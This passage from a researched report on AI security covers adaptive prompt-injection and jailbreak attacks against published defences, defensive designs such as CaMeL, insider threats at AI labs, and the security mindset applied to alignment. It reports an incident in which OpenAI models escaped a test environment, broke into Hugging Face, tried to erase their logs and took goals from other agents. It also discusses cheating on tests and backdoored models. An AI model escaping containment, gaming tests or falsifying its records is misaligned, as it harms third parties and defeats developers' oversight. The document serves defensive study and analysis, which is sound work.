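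Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that people who built defences for language models typically tested them on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that took no account of the defence. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which were reported to stop almost all attacks, using a method they expected to suit each one. Their automated methods tried an attack, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

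| Kind of defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 tested) | Mark or repeat the trusted text, or add wording chosen to prevent harmful answers | Above 95 per cent |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Train the model to resist collected examples | 96 to 100 per cent |
| Filters (4) | Have a separate model check the text for attacks | Above 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for the other |
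| Hidden checks (2) | Test for manipulation using something the attacker isn't supposed to know | Every case for one, 76 to 95 per cent for the other |

One of the trained models had let through only 2 per cent of the attacks in a standard test, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time in the same setting. The hidden checks did little better, although they were meant to stay secret from the attacker. Attacks on one of them succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 per cent when the attacker knew its full design, so secrecy gave only modest protection.

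Nasr and colleagues compared automated attacks with human ones on a subset of cases. Automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests only with automated attacks will therefore probably overestimate a product's security.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, and they let attacks on filters use the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not see. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as one part of a larger defence because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

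Even so, the study makes it very hard to trust a near-zero score on a list of old attacks. A good score against adaptive attackers is better evidence, but it still shows only that the testers failed to break the defence with the time and ideas they had.

### Measurements from 2026

Figures Anthropic published in February 2026 show that the success of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the product around the model. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

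If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 78 per cent after eight tries and be almost certain long before the 200th. The actual rate rose much more slowly, presumably because some attacks or tasks were far easier for the model to resist than others. That is mildly encouraging, but an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds more often than not, which a score for single attempts would not show.

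According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. Indirect attacks arrive in outside content such as web pages, which agents spend much of their time reading. The model failed on roughly one indirect attack in 35, nearly 300 times the rate for direct attacks. A company might accept that failure rate in an assistant that summarises news, but is unlikely to accept it in one that can make payments.

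Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Both statements could be true even if less serious failures were common.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), outside testers used four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises such as ciphers succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model reworded the request after each refusal. Developers have evidently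 learned to stop familiar tricks, but the adaptive attacker that Nasr and colleagues warned about remains a problem.

Training AI agents on more prompt injection attacks can leave them easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reported in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A red team, the people or programs that attack a system to test it, can produce thousands of successes that are really one attack repeated. A model trained on them sees many examples but little variety.

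In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that customers need protection, just as developers have an interest in showing that their models are robust. Their figures use different attacks and tasks, so they should not be read as a single trend. But both sets of figures indicate that the best models of 2026 resist most attacks and that none can be relied on to resist all.

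### Products that can survive a successful attack

Even if a model sometimes obeys the wrong person, its designers can limit what it is able to do. David C suggests thinking of such a model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable. The designer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct control of every tool the model can use. If the answer is unacceptable, the model should have fewer tools, or the company should not use a language model for that job.

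The safeguards that matter most are in ordinary software outside the model, which applies fixed rules regardless of what the model reads. One simple rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C credits this rule to a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company has no right to open its customer database, so an assistant reading that email should not be able to open the database either. This applies the security principle of least privilege, with the model's privileges changing according to what it is reading.

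A more elaborate design separates trusted from untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the person named in a document. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to open the document, find the address, and send the notes. The second model reads the document and extracts the address, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks which information came from the document, and checks each action against security rules.

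An instruction planted in the document can't add a step to the program because the model that wrote the program never read the document. It could still make the second model return the wrong address, so the software has to check where the notes are going. If the rules allow that address, the attack succeeds. The design also doesn't protect against false information, so planted text could still make a summary misleading.

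CaMeL's approach also makes agents less flexible. A design that prevents emails from determining an agent's steps can't also let a user ask the agent to do whatever an email requests. For other work, the loss can be fairly small. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the approach to agents that pass tasks to one another, and EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents' average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when the safeguards applied to each agent separately.

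The results of Nasr and colleagues are a reason to view a score of zero with some suspicion. There is more reason to trust this one because the protection comes from software rules rather than the model's judgement, so rewording an attack doesn't change what the rules permit. An attacker would have to find a mistake in the rules or in the code that enforces them, and engineers can repair such mistakes in the usual way.

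Designers also have to assume that some attacks will get through. David C recommends keeping records of what the model reads, what it writes and which tools it uses. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and repeated failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it works. Blocking known malicious phrases is much less useful.

Many products don't yet follow this advice. In August 2025 the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". *Agents of Chaos* describes 11 case studies from researchers' tests of agents, and some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners. In July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

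David C fears that attacks on AI products will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after companies everywhere had built databases into their websites without protecting them. Safer methods, such as parameterised queries, became the default only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

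### Whether safe AI requires secure AI

In an interview with Pandagle (2026) for *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, Harriet Farlow, the founder of Mileva Security Labs, argues that AI cannot be safe unless it is secure. Farlow mainly means that AI products must resist manipulation, and worries that efforts to prevent the theft of developers' models will draw attention away from this. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar claim for a different reason. Its reason is that solving alignment would not be enough, because an attacker who gains access to the system can remove many of its safeguards.

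Some people in AI safety reply that work like Farlow's concerns today's business products and is of little use against far more capable systems. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI security* partly supports each side. It warns that easily manipulated models put everyone at greater risk from misuse, but also that work in this field "won't always have a long shelf life" because AI changes so quickly.

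Farlow's claim is too strong if taken literally. A chatbot that has no dangerous information and no tools can be easy to manipulate and still do little harm, and limiting a model's reach is meant to make an insecure model safe enough to use. Security also doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems in July 2026 without any outsider manipulating them.

For deliberate misuse, however, the claim is close to true. Anthropic's latest models are an example. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anyone who fully jailbroke Fable would have much of what Anthropic withholds from the public, so the safety of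 releasing it depends on how well its safeguards resist manipulation. Those safeguards will matter more as models become more capable.

The critics have a better case when the danger is a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Such a model could ignore every injected instruction and still deceive its developer, so we would learn nothing about its goals from a perfect score on an injection benchmark. Many specific defences will also become obsolete quickly. The phrase that worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months is now mostly of historical interest, and so are the ciphers that Fable resists.

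Williams-King and colleagues argue that broader lessons from security do apply to loss of control. Malicious software often behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment, and a misaligned model might do the same. This is a reason to distrust reassuring test results, but it is only an analogy, and developers can't use it to find out what a model's goals are.

Limits on what an agent can reach are likely to stay useful for longer than defences against particular attacks. Software that blocks an email assistant from opening the customer database works whether a stranger tricked the assistant into trying or the assistant chose to try on its own. The protection lasts only as long as the agent can't defeat that software. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment, so designers of systems for very capable agents have to treat the agent as a possible attacker.

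## Access control and the insider, human or AI

Access control governs who may use what. Much of it keeps strangers out, which doesn't help against insiders, the people or AI agents who have legitimate access and may misuse it. To guard against them, a company has to limit each insider's access and notice when one misuses it.

### How access control works

Suppose Dana, an engineer at an AI company, has to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. When Dana logs in with a password and a physical key, the system checks that both belong to the same account, which is fairly good evidence that the user is Dana. It then looks up Dana's permissions, which allow Dana to send the model questions and read the answers, but not to copy the weights or change the training data. The system also records each test with the time and Dana's name, and stores the record where Dana can't edit it. Security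 engineers call these steps authentication, authorisation and auditing.

An authentication error carries through to authorization and auditing. If a thief has Dana's password and key, the system will give the thief Dana's access, and the logs will attribute the thief's actions to Dana. Auditing deters people who expect someone to read the logs and lets investigators reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't block anything directly. If nobody reads the logs until the damage is done, auditing helps only the investigators.

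Dana's narrow permissions are an example of least privilege, the principle that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. The company doesn't need to suspect Dana to apply this principle. The same limit reduces the harm if Dana turns out to be dishonest, is tricked or loses the key. Maintaining least privilege takes constant work, because people change teams and keep their old permissions, and a manager tired of requests may approve more access than anyone needs.

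Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Dana runs the test, but somebody else decides whether the company can release the model, and a colleague must approve any change Dana makes to the code that calculates the score. Suppose one employee in a hundred would abuse sole control of a task. If two employees must agree and each decides independently, the chance that both would abuse it is one in 10,000. That figure is much too low if the two are close friends or answer to the same boss.

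### An arrest at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September and concluded it had been there for about two days. The criminal complaint alleges that the engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government.

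OpenAI fired him. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company said that its own models had helped trace the device to a specific employee, and that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. These are allegations, and the law presumes him innocent. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

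OpenAI's statement about the weights is only partly reassuring. A microphone in a meeting room could not have captured terabytes of weights, but it could have picked up research ideas. RAND's experts thought even weak attackers could obtain such ideas through people.

If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had a rule about who could enter the room but did not fully enforce it. The engineer could apparently get in without permission, and ABC News reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television where the recorder had been.

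A better lock might have prevented this, but it would not stop a spy who was allowed to attend the meetings and so didn't need a recorder. Access control provides no way to predict whether people entitled to a secret will pass it on, so companies also try to assess those people and to spot foreign intelligence services that try to recruit them.

### Counter-espionage at AI companies

AI companies are hiring quickly for counterintelligence, often from government. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and the head of one security consultancy told Reuters that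 demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. These counts depend on how job titles are classified, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report on how three companies protect themselves from state spying. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it vets employees strictly. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that its other employees can't enter.

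At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit the lab. This is a fairly pure form of least privilege, since access depends on what people's work requires and not on their rank. The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so outsiders know roughly what the companies have set up but not how well it works. There is some reason to doubt that it works well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December that security reviews had put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale. On RAND's scale, level three is the lowest level meant to stop insiders.

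Some spies may try to become insiders by applying for a job. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing before its stock market listing in November that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that it expected more of them. If a company hires someone under a false name, authentication won't expose them, because it only checks that the person logging in is the one who was given the account.

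According to Constantin, the filing also warns that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. A check at hiring would miss this, which is one reason for the repeated screening that RAND recommends.

Recruiters rarely begin by asking for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whose advice Ma reports, says they may approach someone at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep things secret. O'Neill also thinks companies need a way for other people to step in when an executive won't listen to the security staff. That is probably the hardest kind of separation of duties to maintain, because the security staff ultimately work for the person they would have to overrule.

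### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do much of the work at frontier developers. They need credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to write code, run experiments and analyse results. An agent that misuses its credentials is an insider threat, much like a dishonest employee.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the day before OpenAI took responsibility, it had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub. METR, a research group that measures AI models' abilities and risks, has documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent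 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such cases and investigate the most serious in depth.

An AI model most resembles a human insider in the access it has. OpenAI's models were already running on its computers, on tasks it had set, when they began to exceed their permissions. The familiar defences therefore still apply. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, because an agent may attack the controls themselves.

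Least privilege may be easier to apply to AI agents than to employees. Employees who lost all their access at the end of each task would complain, and their work would suffer. Software can give an agent its own identity and a single key, then cancel both when the task ends, perhaps ten minutes later. A separate identity also keeps the audit records useful, because if an agent uses an employee's account, nobody can tell from the records which of them did what.

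Both human and AI insiders can also have hidden aims. An employee may secretly work for a foreign government, and a model may have a secret loyalty or a goal that its developer never intended. An employer can't find out about either just by asking. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test, but this aim was not especially well hidden, since their written reasoning was often explicit about it. People missed it because OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of that reasoning for these tests.

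The comparison between human and AI insiders begins to fail when an agent has many copies. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). With so many agents, misbehaviour that is rare in each one becomes likely somewhere in the group. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing a line, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent. The same calculation applies to a company of 1,200 people, but a company takes years to hire that many, while the number of agents can double in an afternoon.

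OpenAI found that some agents adopted goals from other agents. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems outside its task, but continued after another told it to go ahead. In access control terms, it did not verify the other agent's identity or check whether that agent could authorise the action.

Copies also weaken separation of duties. The figure of one in 10,000 for two dishonest employees assumed that they decided independently. If one copy of a model approves another's work, the two may share the same flaw, and the chance that both go wrong could be close to one in a hundred. Copies won't always agree, since what a model has read affects what it does. Some of OpenAI's agents judged the activity unethical and refused to take part, but they did not stop the rest. A human reviewer, or a model from another developer, would probably be more independent than a second copy.

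Developers' greatest advantage over ordinary employers is in the records they can keep. A company can store everything an agent reads, writes and does, including its written reasoning, whereas it can't read its employees' thoughts and would break the law if it recorded everything they said at home. It can also put the same model back in the same situation thousands of times to see how often it misbehaves. In its investigation, OpenAI searched the records of millions of attempts at tasks.

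These records are useful only if someone checks them in time and the agent can't falsify them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it in hindsight, after improving its monitoring during the investigation. The technical report also describes attempts by the models to alter or erase their own records, but none that OpenAI observed changed the logs used for monitoring. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch, and the developer would have to rely on records of its actions.

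Employee vetting doesn't carry over well to AI models. Investigators screen employees by looking at debts, foreign contacts, travel and previous jobs, which can reveal a motive or an exploitable weakness. A model has no private life, and its nearest equivalent to a personal history is its training, so the provenance records and audits that help to detect tampering also serve as a kind of background check. These checks need repeating more often than an employee's because further training can change a model in a few days.

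Nobody can blackmail a model in the usual way, because it has no family to threaten and no gambling debts. But a prompt injection can redirect an agent with a few sentences, while a foreign service may need months to win over an employee. O'Neill's warning signs would be of little use against prompt injection because there is no relationship between attacker and agent to notice.

Most employees also know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison, which deters some who would otherwise be tempted. A company can delete a model or lock it away, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model after the break-in, but there is no good reason to expect this threat to deter a model as punishment deters a person. If a model did care about being shut down, it might only learn to hide its behaviour. Companies therefore have to rely less on deterrence and more on preventing harm and stopping it quickly.

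### The response to the break-in

*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, because the models had compromised another company's platform, but came to see misalignment as the cause. Its choice of outside help reflects both views. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. It had also asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face had meanwhile begun its own investigation using open-source models.

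After an ordinary intrusion, a company mainly wants to know what the intruder reached and how to keep them out. The motive matters mostly to the police. When the intruder is a model, its developer also has to understand why it acted as it did, because other copies, and later models with similar training, may do the same. That is a question for safety researchers, and CrowdStrike could not answer it with its usual methods.

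*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of only six days. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing from the report that was important to their conclusions.

Their report covers 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine a narrower period, from 7 to 13 July. Either way, the outside review left out late May, when an OpenAI team first saw warning signs, and the week after 13 July, when the models turned back to OpenAI's own networks. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of how it handled those weeks.

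By that account, the team that saw the signs in May did not get their significance across to the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July. Those leaders had the affected system repaired, and the tests resumed. Preventing this mistake did not require a new kind of technology. The same failure can occur with a human insider if a manager notices an employee's odd behaviour but never tells the security team.

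OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. After the most serious alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. Requiring approval to restart could also separate duties, if someone other than the project's researchers makes the decision. OpenAI does not say who decides in its public summary.

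Software can still do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, which Axios says took place over a weekend, so there were roughly 150 events in an average half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. In the technical report, the company promises to centralise incident response. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This would close the gap that had let the July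 tests run unmonitored. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind.

OpenAI also reorganised its safety work that summer, which affects who handles problems like the break-in, although the changes were not a response to it. On 11 July, ten days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times later reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A merger could help researchers and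 safety staff warn each other faster, but it could also weaken separation of duties if the person responsible for finishing a model on time also oversees the people who might delay it.

Outside assessors could restore some of that independence. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors will be insiders too, with access that a foreign intelligence service would value. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

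## Whether the security mindset carries over to alignment

An AI company can adopt security engineers' access controls and audits with little change. Some writers on alignment think it could learn more from how those engineers think. They call this the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail as well as how it should work.

The usual reference is Bruce Schneier's *Wired* essay. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer to send in with an address so that the company could post some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a buyer wrote down. He also praises a student on a security course who got her car back from a dealership by giving only her last name. She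 wondered who else could have collected the car, whereas most customers would be pleased with the easy service.

A related habit is to fix failures that look harmless. CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a response to Schneier from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, discusses companies that sent email with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain none of them owned. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, along with returned copies of misaddressed messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A very clever employee might have foreseen this, but never using addresses the company didn't control would have prevented it without that foresight.

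Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter replied that engineers mostly study accidental failures, such as those caused by floods and lightning strikes, while security professionals study failures that someone causes deliberately. Many writers distinguish safety from security in the same way, which raises the question of how the security mindset helps alignment researchers when there is no attacker.

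### Ordinary paranoia and the harder half

In November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the alignment of very capable AI, published two fictional dialogues about the security mindset. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, divides the mindset into two halves. In the easier half, which Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia", a programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one. In the harder half, the programmer finds the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and removes as many as possible.

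His main example is a computer that checks passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the password file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. For more protection, the programmer can encrypt that key and hide another, and so on up to seven. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each key. If the chances were independent, an attacker would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But an attacker who finds a way to read the whole disk gets every key at once, so the true risk is close to the risk of that single flaw.

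Someone with the full mindset asks why the computer has to store passwords at all. It can instead store a one-way hash of each password, a number that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type in. The designer should protect the file anyway, in case the hash has a weakness, but the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

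Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself overnight while its programmers sleep. When someone told him it was unlikely to gain abilities that quickly, he answered that its designers shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system measure its own progress and stop at a set limit until a programmer approved more. They could also require an operator's approval before the AI used any new ability, so that safety didn't depend on someone reaching a stop button in time. By this standard, OpenAI's rule that staff have 30 minutes to rule out a serious alarm is ordinary paranoia, because it assumes that little can go wrong in half an hour.

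One solution in the password example is better than the other, but this doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's suspicion that two kinds of mind produced them. He thinks the harder skill is rare and that many people may be unable to learn it, though his evidence is mostly impressions of the profession and badly designed login pages. Schneier also wondered how much of the mindset is innate, but wrote that anyone can exercise it by looking at the world from an attacker's point of view.

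### From attackers to optimisers

The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), extends the idea beyond attackers to any system under strong "optimisation pressure". Optimisation here means searching through many possibilities for those that score well on some measure. The argument has four steps:

1. Strong optimisation pushes a system into states that its designers did not foresee.
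2. Attackers apply this kind of pressure.
3. A capable AI system, or the process that trains it, may apply it too.
4. The builders of such AI systems therefore need the design habits of security.

A calculation from the first dialogue supports the opening step. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, they are such a tiny fraction of the total that a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky concludes that the search matters much more than the searcher's hostility.

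Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, adds that a list of failed attacks on a design doesn't prove that the next attack will fail. Attackers broke 12 published defences for language models by adapting to each one, which is good evidence that this risk is real.

The step from attackers to AI is the controversial one, and it covers at least two worries. One is that an AI will do exactly what its designers rewarded, in a way they hadn't imagined. In Arbital's example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. But the AI could score much higher by setting up devices that send it encrypted streams of zeros, which look random, and then reveal the key, so that a huge quantity of data shrinks to almost nothing. This could happen without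 an attack or a malfunction, because a search would find a strategy that the designer missed.

Training can run this kind of search even when the model being trained has no plans. Developers commonly train a chatbot using a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score the chatbot's answers. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, training will make the chatbot more confident whether or not it is right. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that most alignment proposals rely on helper models of this sort and will fail if the main model learns to exploit them. It rates the risk as high for training with a learned reward model. It adds that the "adversary" might simply be stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step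 to improve its score.

The other worry is that training will produce a model with a goal of its own, which it hides. A commenter on the Arbital entry accepted only the first worry as an obvious case for caution. In the commenter's view, it is sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so very well, but far more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may create a malicious superintelligence. The reply was that natural selection did something similar when it selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things. A system with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one, and its developers would then face something very like a spy.

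The security habits that would carry over to alignment include keeping designs simple enough to reason about and presuming that a scheme is flawed until outsiders have attacked it for a long time. Some of these make sense even without an opponent. Arbital gives the example of NASA, which faces no intelligent adversary in space but would still reject software that crashed only when seven planets lined up. A probe has to work the first time, and a crash in a bizarre situation shows that the engineers have misunderstood their own code. The NASA comparison is perhaps a better reason for caution with very capable AI than the comparison with attackers, because it depends only on some mistakes being too damaging to learn from.

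Ladish and Heim give two examples of failing to apply the security mindset. In the first, developers worry that a code-writing model might be a security threat, put it in a container (standard software that separates a program from the rest of the computer), and assume this solves the problem. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 make this example look less hypothetical. In the second, developers use a tool that reads a model's internal activity and find that the model is stating things it represents as false. They then use the tool's output to train the model to stop. The model might become honest, but it might instead learn to represent falsehoods in a way the tool can't detect, and the developers would lose their only warning.

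Supporters of the comparison with security also recognise its limit: an AI developer can try to build a system that doesn't want to cause harm, whereas a bank can't choose to have no burglars. Arbital describes building such a system as the first line of defence, and security against a hostile superintelligence as unobtainable. On this view, containers and monitoring are a precaution in case the first line fails.

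A commenter on the entry objected that some approaches to controlling AI would fail for dull reasons, such as making a system a hundred times more expensive to run, and that researchers who focus on exotic failures may never find a usable approach. The commenter would look for workable ideas first and apply the security mindset later, and guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. That is reasonable advice for research, but riskier for companies already releasing products.

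### What people with security experience expect

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's claim that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. His reasons were that an AI system that works in the real world has to stay reliable when people try to interfere with it, and that any serious failure that could arise naturally in a very capable AI will probably be "engineered by an adversary" first.

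The first claim is too broad if taken literally, since a thief can copy a model's weights without exposing any fault in its goals. The prediction about timing is more useful. If Christiano is right, alignment researchers can study failures while they still do fairly little harm, by watching what attackers do to existing models. Hidden behaviour fits this pattern well. Researchers deliberately trained models to write insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year, so they could study hidden behaviour without waiting for a model to develop it by accident. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, because the models were trying to cheat on a test and no attacker had directed them to. Developers who wait for an attacker to demonstrate each failure first will therefore sometimes act too late.

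Christiano also proposed using adversaries in training. A red team gets access to a trained model and tries to construct a believable situation in which the model would fail catastrophically. If the team succeeds, the developers add the case to the training and the team tries again. If the team can't find such a situation, the developers have some evidence that a catastrophe is less likely. The strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company's own testers can't find everything that users find after a release.

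*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) offers a longer list of lessons, drawn from more than 20 years of attacking and defending software professionally. elspood asked programmers to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way to misuse it. For example, a shop's programmers might ask whether a customer who pays minus $100 gets a refund. Most engineers found this way of thinking difficult, but one or two enthusiasts greatly improved a team's chances. This is more encouraging than Yudkowsky's second dialogue, in which he argues that a novel project needs someone with the full mindset at about cofounder level.

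Another lesson is that a list of forbidden inputs does not fix the underlying flaw. One of elspood's clients had the same flaw in its website every year because its programmers kept writing more complicated filters against the last attack, when they should have encoded the site's output so that a browser would never mistake a visitor's text for code. Even so, elspood recommends listing forbidden inputs, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood the remedy. Alignment researchers may have fewer examples to learn from, since the first real one could, in elspood's view, be fatal.

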